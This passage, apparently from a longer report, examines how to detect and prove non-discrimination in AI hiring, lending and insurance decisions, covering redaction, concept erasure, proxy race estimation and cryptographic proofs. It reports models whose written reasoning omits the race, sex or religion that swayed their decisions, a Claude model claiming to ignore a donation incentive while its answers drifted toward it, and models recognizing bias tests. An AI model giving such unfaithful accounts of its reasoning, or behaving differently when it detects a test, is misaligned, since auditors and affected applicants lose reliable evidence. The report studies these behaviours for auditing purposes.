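The same instruction can also work on one system and fail on another. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to grade texts labeled as the work of various AI models, although a single model had written them all. The agents gave higher grades to texts labeled with the names of more capable models. Asking for fair ratings removed the bias from Anthropic's Claude Code but not from OpenAI's Codex. The label was irrelevant rather than protected, but an instruction to disregard race faces the same difficulty, because race remains in the text and the model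 can still use it.

### Redacting the text

An employer could remove the fact before giving the application to the model. Some public employers already strip names, gender and nationality from applications. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested how much nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could infer from the remaining text. They wrote 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. Versions of the same résumé differed only in a final section on activities and interests, which hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or at none.

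The models identified the intended background 76 percent of the time. They were always right when the hints were most explicit, but with the faintest hints the rate ranged from 9 percent for one model to 69 percent for another. A filter that deletes named fields would leave all these hints in place, and deleting the whole section would also remove evidence of what the applicant has done.

Yet the hints barely affected the models' scores. Any effect shared by the minority backgrounds was smaller than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. As with the X-ray models, the models could infer an attribute without necessarily relying on it. But every résumé met all the job's mandatory criteria, and most of the models shortlisted everyone, so the experiment could not show whether background would decide a close case.

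Forcing the models to choose made them look severely biased here too. When the prompt forbade ties, the models selected minority résumés at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo ones, far below the four-fifths guideline. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94 percent of comparisons, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

Karvonen and Marks found a clearer effect after redaction. They took anonymized résumés and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Models favored candidates from the Black colleges even though the résumés contained no names or stated race. Redacting colleges as well would remove this cue but also hide a qualification that employers may legitimately consider.

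### Finding and neutralizing the attribute inside the model

A third remedy, concept erasure, edits the model's representation of the text instead of the text itself. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates that list layer by layer. If an attribute shifts these lists in a consistent direction, a developer can look for that direction and neutralize it.

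Karvonen and Marks began with artificial prompts that described people of different races or sexes. They averaged the activations for each group, giving r₁ and r₂, and calculated

d = (r₁ − r₂) ÷ σ

where σ is how much each number in the list normally varies. Dividing by σ stops numbers that always fluctuate widely from dominating the result. Scaling d to length 1 gives a direction u. Any activation v then has a position along that direction, ⟨v, u⟩, which is a single number.

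Suppose text about Black candidates averages 3 on this line and text about White candidates averages 1. If position on the line also separates the groups in new text, the model represents race in a form that is easy to read. Researchers often check this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns its own direction from labeled examples.

The edit moves every activation to the midpoint b between the two averages, which is 2 in this example:

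v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Activations at 3.4 and 0.8 both move to 2, and their components at right angles to u stay the same. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit in every layer and to every piece of text, and neutralized race and sex together. A simpler method moves every activation to 0, but in early trials this left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. This may be because 0 can be far from the values that either group normally produces, as it is from most of the values here.

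The last step is to measure the decisions again, along with the model's general ability. In the realistic hiring tests, the edit usually reduced gaps to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5. The cost to general ability, measured by a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU, depended on the model:

| Model | Exam score before | Exam score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
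| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The edit also reduced the preference for graduates of Black colleges, even though the prompts used to find the direction had nothing to do with colleges. This is good evidence that the models relied internally on race. If they had been responding only to a college's prestige or location, neutralizing race should have made little difference.

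LEACE, an erasure method, edits activations so that every group has exactly the same average. This mathematically guarantees that a linear probe can do no better than giving everyone the same probability of belonging to a group. The guarantee does not cover probes that combine numbers in more complicated ways. Suppose each activation has just two numbers. Half of group A is at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half of group B is at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear probe fails. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for everyone in A and −1 for everyone in B. The later layers of a language model can compute combinations like this.

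The guarantee also applies only to data like those used to calculate the averages. Karvonen and Marks took their directions from artificial prompts and applied them to real résumés, so the evidence that their edit works comes from the decisions they measured, not from a theorem. Such transfer can fail, and they report that an earlier attempt by other researchers to erase race from two smaller models roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the prompt changed.

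Erasure suits some tasks better than others. An employer rarely needs to know an applicant's sex, but a triage assistant that could not represent a patient's sex might overlook pregnancy as a cause of abdominal pain. Erasure also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a commercial model usually cannot apply it without the developer's help.

### Why the model's stated reasons are weak evidence

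Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a compliance officer could search that text for any mention of race. Karvonen and Marks checked Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning in a test where it chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. They found no mention of race or sex in the reasoning for the 63 résumés where changing one of them had reversed the decision.

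Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. One language model reads a sample of applications and suggests facts that might influence decisions. It then writes two versions of each application, one that emphasizes a suggested fact and one that removes it. The method flags the fact if it shifts decisions significantly but the model making the decisions cites it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

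They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The unmentioned biases in hiring again favored women and Black candidates, mostly by 3 to 5 points. In one loan application, adding one sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The applicant's debt-to-income ratio was the same in both versions, but in its reasoning, Claude treated it as a fatal weakness in one and a minor concern in the other. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

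In many other cases the models did cite the protected attribute, so Arcuschin and colleagues left those out of their list of hidden biases. They counted even a remark that sex was not a factor as a mention. Such remarks may not be reliable either. In one of Betley and colleagues' tests, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and added that a good cause would get a donation if the estimate stayed below 40 million. According to the summary of its reasoning, Claude repeatedly said it would ignore the donation and be honest, while its estimate fell from 54 million to 48, then 41, and finally 36. A Qwen model given a similar bet openly reasoned about reaching the number that helped the good cause.

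The giraffe-spots example shows why a statement such as "I will not consider the applicant's race" proves little. If a model's reasoning lists race as a reason for rejection, the employer has good evidence of a problem. If the reasoning mentions only experience and qualifications, the employer still has to test whether changing the applicant's race changes the decision. Colorado's new law requires companies to explain software's role in adverse decisions, and without this test an employer could pass on a sincere but false explanation.

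### Models that recognize a test

One weakness of attribute-change tests is that a model may recognize them. Vohra and Ravikiran showed their models the same application under four names and later asked what the request had been for. The models called it a test of fairness or bias in 89 percent of their open-ended answers and all of their multiple-choice answers. They had also ranked the four candidates equal in every case.

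That could mean the models behave well when they notice a test, but the experiment does not establish it, because otherwise identical applications may simply deserve a tie. The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, and they called those sets bias tests just as often.

The researchers therefore also hid the names among applications of varying quality. The models then described the task as a bias test without being asked only 2 percent of the time, and their rankings still showed no detectable racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran had set out to check an earlier study of charitable aid, which found disparities several times larger when the test was disguised. They reran its materials on their five models and found differences in the same direction, but these were too uncertain to rule out chance.

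Research on other kinds of evaluation is also mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on six models, and the probes distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six, scoring above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report that leading models often recognize evaluations, but that the measured rate depends on how researchers ask and on which model produced the ordinary conversations used for comparison. Recognizing a test may not change behavior much. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 percent in how often they complied with requests, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

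None of those experiments measured discrimination, so an auditor cannot assume the effect is small for discrimination too. Mixing altered résumés into real applications would make a test harder to recognize. It would also give the model the company details and hiring targets that brought out the bias in Karvonen and Marks' experiments.

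## Proving compliance without exposing the model or the data

Showing that a decision ignores race or sex usually requires data on race or sex. If a model has a race field, an auditor can change the entry and see whether the decision changes, without knowing anyone's real race. If it has no such field, the auditor needs a record of each person's race to check whether addresses or schools stand in for it. Rules against using race as an input often discourage organizations from keeping those records. Companies also treat their models as trade secrets, so an auditor who has the data may still not get to see the model.

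### Europe's exception for sensitive data

EU data-protection law generally bars organizations from processing "special categories" of personal data. The list, reproduced in an annotated text of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A European lender therefore needs an exception to test for racial bias, but not to test for sex bias.

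The original AI Act of 2024 gave this exception only to developers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. The European Commission proposed widening it in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the exception to a new Article 4a, in force since July 27. The exception now also covers organizations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI. According to the regulation, bias can come from how an organization uses a system, and it also arises in tools such as those that score applications for public permits.

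An organization may use the exception only if the processing is "strictly necessary" for testing, a standard that the May agreement restored, according to Mondaq. It may not use the exception if synthetic or anonymized data would do. It must limit and document access to the data, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

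Some of these conditions make outside checks harder. A company apparently cannot use the exception to share its customers' ethnicity data with an independent auditor. If it updates the model after deleting the data, it may have to collect the data again. The exception also doesn't require anyone to test for bias. Developers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to do so, but the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

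### Guessing race from surname and address

Most American lenders outside the mortgage market may not ask applicants their race, so they and their regulators estimate it. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ sum over r′ of P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

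Here r is a racial group, s is a surname and g is a small area. P(r | s) comes from a census list of 151,671 surnames, in which 73 percent of people named Smith are non-Hispanic white. P(g | r) is the share of the group's national population that lives in the area.

To simplify, suppose that 73 percent of people named Smith are white and the other 27 percent are Black. Suppose also that 1 in 100,000 of the country's white adults and 10 in 100,000 of its Black adults live in a particular area. The probability that a Smith who lives there is Black is 0.27 × 10 ÷ (0.27 × 10 + 0.73 × 1), or 79 percent.

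The CFPB left out people whose surnames were not on the list, roughly a tenth of the population. The formula also assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each racial group, but relatives who share a surname often live near each other. *STRATA* (2025) reports an error rate of 15.1 percent among Florida voters.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that even a fairly accurate estimate of race can badly distort a measured gap. Suppose an insurer charges Black customers $1,200 on average and white customers $1,000. If 30 percent of the customers labeled Black are really white, the average for customers labeled Black is $1,140. If 10 percent of the customers labeled white are really Black, the average for customers labeled white is $1,020. The measured gap is then $120 instead of the true $200.

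Errors can also inflate a gap. The formula tends to label Black people in mostly white areas as white. If insurers charge more in mostly Black areas, the people it labels Black will disproportionately be those who pay the most. Xin and colleagues found distortions in both directions when they compared estimated race with North Carolina voters' self-reported race. According to *STRATA*, such errors have biased measured gaps in small-business loan approval rates by up to 43 percent.

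The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied on estimates of borrowers' race in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether these estimates could justify large penalties. The bureau no longer pursues disparate impact, but Mondaq advises lenders to keep testing for it because other laws still impose liability.

### Secure computation

*Blind Justice* (2018), by Niki Kilbertus, Adrià Gascón and colleagues, proposed testing for bias without letting anyone see applicants' protected attributes. Each applicant splits the attribute into two random-looking numbers, and gives one to the company and the other to a regulator. In this example, 1 means that the applicant belongs to the protected group:

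| Applicant | Attribute | Company's number | Regulator's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| B | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Total | 2 | 124 | 178 |

In each row, the last two digits of the sum give the attribute. For A, 37 + 64 = 101, which ends in 01. Neither the company nor the regulator can learn anything about the attribute from its own number alone. To count the applicants who belong to the group, each adds up its own column and they exchange totals. Here, 124 + 178 = 302, which ends in 02, so two applicants belong to the group. If they do this separately for approved and rejected applicants, they can calculate each group's approval rate. More elaborate versions can multiply hidden numbers, which is enough to train a model.

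The two parties in this example learn a fact about outcomes, which helps enforce an outcome rule but doesn't show which facts the model used. The secrecy fails if the company and the regulator pool their numbers, or if they publish a total for a single applicant. Nothing stops applicants from misreporting their race. In Europe, Article 4a forbids giving another party access to the attribute, and it is unclear whether giving a regulator half of a split attribute counts as access.

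### Deliberately noised attributes

In the insurance method of Zhang and colleagues, the trusted third party that holds the noised record of each customer's sex also calculates the prices. The insurer sends it the other data, which the insurer can first transform to hide the details, and gets prices back.

In the earlier example, flipping 20 percent of the entries shrank the difference between men's and women's average claims from €260 to €156. With groups of equal size, an error rate of e multiplies the difference by 1 − 2e, so the third party divides €156 by 0.6 to recover the original difference. Dividing also magnifies chance variation, so the insurer needs about 2.8 times as many customers for the same precision. At an error rate of 40 percent, it needs 25 times as many.

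More privacy requires more data, and a 20 percent error rate gives little privacy. If half the customers are women, a record that says "woman" is still right 80 percent of the time. The third party also has to know the error rate or estimate it well. If it assumed 10 percent when the true rate was 20 percent, it would estimate the difference at €195.

Nobody certifies anything in this arrangement, so a regulator has to trust that the third party used the agreed formula. The third party also returns separate prices for men and women, which an insurer could misuse if it later learned a customer's sex.

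### Formal verification

Testing covers only the profiles that a tester submits. Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every possible profile. For input rules, the statement that researchers most often try to prove is

f(x, d) = f(x, d′) for all x

where f is the model's decision, x stands for the permitted facts, and d and d′ are any two values of the protected attribute. This is influence on the output, written as an equation.

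*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) describes a tool that joins a network to a copy of itself. Both copies receive the same x but different values of d, and the tool searches for an x on which they disagree. The tool may find one, prove that there is none, or run out of time. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) cite a 2023 study of 25 classifiers in which 19 failed and 6 were undecided.

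Verifiers often save time by calculating a range for each part of the network instead of trying every input. Suppose one part computes income + 5d, another computes 5d, and the score is the first minus the second. The score always equals income, so d has no influence. But for an income of 40 and a d of 0 or 1, the first part ranges from 40 to 45 and the second from 0 to 5. A verifier that treats these ranges as independent can establish only that the score lies between 35 and 45. If the cut-off for approval is 38, the verifier cannot rule out that d changes the decision, so it cannot certify the model. Verifiers that track formulas as well as ranges avoid some of these failures but take more computation.

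Developers can also change the model until a proof succeeds. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for adjusting a network so that changing the protected attributes of anyone in a chosen set provably doesn't change the decision about them. Across four datasets, the repair removed about 96 percent of the unfairness in the full data, compared with 71 percent for the best earlier method. The proof covers only the chosen people and others very similar to them. Zhang and Sun instead start training from a network that provably ignores the protected attribute, and restrict each update so that it still does.

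### Zero-knowledge proofs

A regulator normally needs the model's parameters to check such a proof, but a zero-knowledge proof removes that need. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that reveals nothing about the parameters but prevents the company from later swapping them for others. The company then proves that the committed model has a stated property, and anyone can check the proof without learning the parameters.

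Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, present PANDA, which handles much larger networks than earlier systems of this kind. These are some of its average running times on one processor core:

| Network | Property | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition, 2.9 million parameters | small changes to the image don't change the answer | 226 seconds | 10 seconds |
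| Same size, with a smoother activation function (tanh) | same | 334 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Income prediction, layers of 8 and 2 neurons | fairness | 35 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

The large networks only classify handwritten digits. Zhong and colleagues ran their only fairness test once, on a tiny network. Each proof covers one input and its close neighbors, so proofs for 10,000 applicants would take a lender about 97 hours on a single core, even with the tiny network. Mistral Small 24B, one of the language models in the hiring experiments, has about 8,000 times as many parameters as PANDA's largest network.

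The timings also leave out the step that makes the proofs fully zero-knowledge, which Zhong and colleagues expect to increase them by only a small constant factor. PANDA reveals the network's layout, and its proofs apply to a version of the network with rounded numbers. Rounding made little difference to the largest standard network, but in the fairness test, which used coarser rounding, the result differed by 12.6 percent from the exact calculation.

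Other systems, such as FairZK and OATH, prove statistics about whole groups, which suits an outcome rule.

### A model that passes by using proxies

Suppose a lender calculates the probability that each applicant is Black from surname and address, using the CFPB's formula, and rejects everyone above 50 percent:

f(x, d) = reject if P(Black | x) > 0.5, otherwise approve

The protected attribute d does not appear on the right-hand side, so f(x, d) = f(x, d′) for all x, and changing d never changes the decision. The Smith in the earlier example is rejected at 79 percent whatever race the file records. A zero-knowledge proof of this property would be valid and would hide the formula from the regulator.

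A lender is unlikely to write that rule down, but a learned system can approximate it. Deleting the race field makes the property true of any model, including one that does this. Cryptography can in principle certify any property that the parties can write as a calculation, so regulators could, for example, ask for proof that an insurer averaged out sex by an agreed formula. But they would have to settle on the formula first, and actuaries and legal scholars still disagree about whether averaging works.

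### Records that a proof depends on

A proof treats everything in x as permitted. If a lender stores race under the name "customer segment", the property can hold even though the model uses race directly. A regulator therefore needs a fixed list of inputs, like the one driverless-car makers must supply, and an explanation of what each field contains and how the company produced it.

Records of where the training data came from matter for a similar reason. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have data governance practices that cover, among other things, design choices, data collection and the original purpose of personal data. Cryptography can help with part of this, because a developer can commit to a dataset and prove that it trained the model on that data. But *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that such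 proofs take the dataset as given, so they don't protect against a developer who forges it. A valid proof also would not have protected applicants to the British medical school whose program learned from biased admissions files, since it would only have confirmed that the program was trained on those files.

Ceccon and colleagues suggest adding a "data bias profile" to these records, with measurements that include how accurately a separate model can predict the protected attribute from the permitted facts. If that accuracy is high, a regulator can tell that the equation above proves little. Measuring it requires data on the protected attribute, so the original conflict applies here too.

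Finally, the company has to show that it uses the model it certified. A commitment lets the company attach to each decision a proof that the committed model produced it. Without such proofs, an inspector has to compare the certified file with the one on the company's servers, and repeat this after every update. Neither check covers what happens outside the model, such as a manager who overrides its decisions or a filter that removes applicants before the model sees them.

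### Which evidence fits which sense of use

| Evidence | Use as an input | Influence on the output | Internal reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified list of the deployed model's inputs | shows whether the model receives the attribute | rules it out if the attribute is absent | none |
| Proof that f(x, d) = f(x, d′), public or zero-knowledge | none, since a model can receive a fact and ignore it | rules it out for the profiles covered | none |
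| Secure computation of approval rates | none | none | a gap is a reason to investigate |
| Pricing with noised attributes | keeps the attribute out of the final price formula | rules it out if the third party follows the method | reduces the effect of proxies, without testing for reliance |
| Record of how well permitted facts predict the attribute | none | none | shows that reliance is possible |

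Evidence of internal reliance has to come from inside the model, for example from checking whether decisions change after concept erasure. That test requires the model's parameters and examples labeled with the protected attribute, the two things companies and customers most want to keep private. Its advantage over a proof about every possible applicant is that it consists of ordinary runs of the model before and after the edit. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2026 system for proving that a language model produced a given output. A company could in principle use such proofs to report the result of an erasure test without revealing its parameters, though an auditor would still have to choose the examples and know each one's group.
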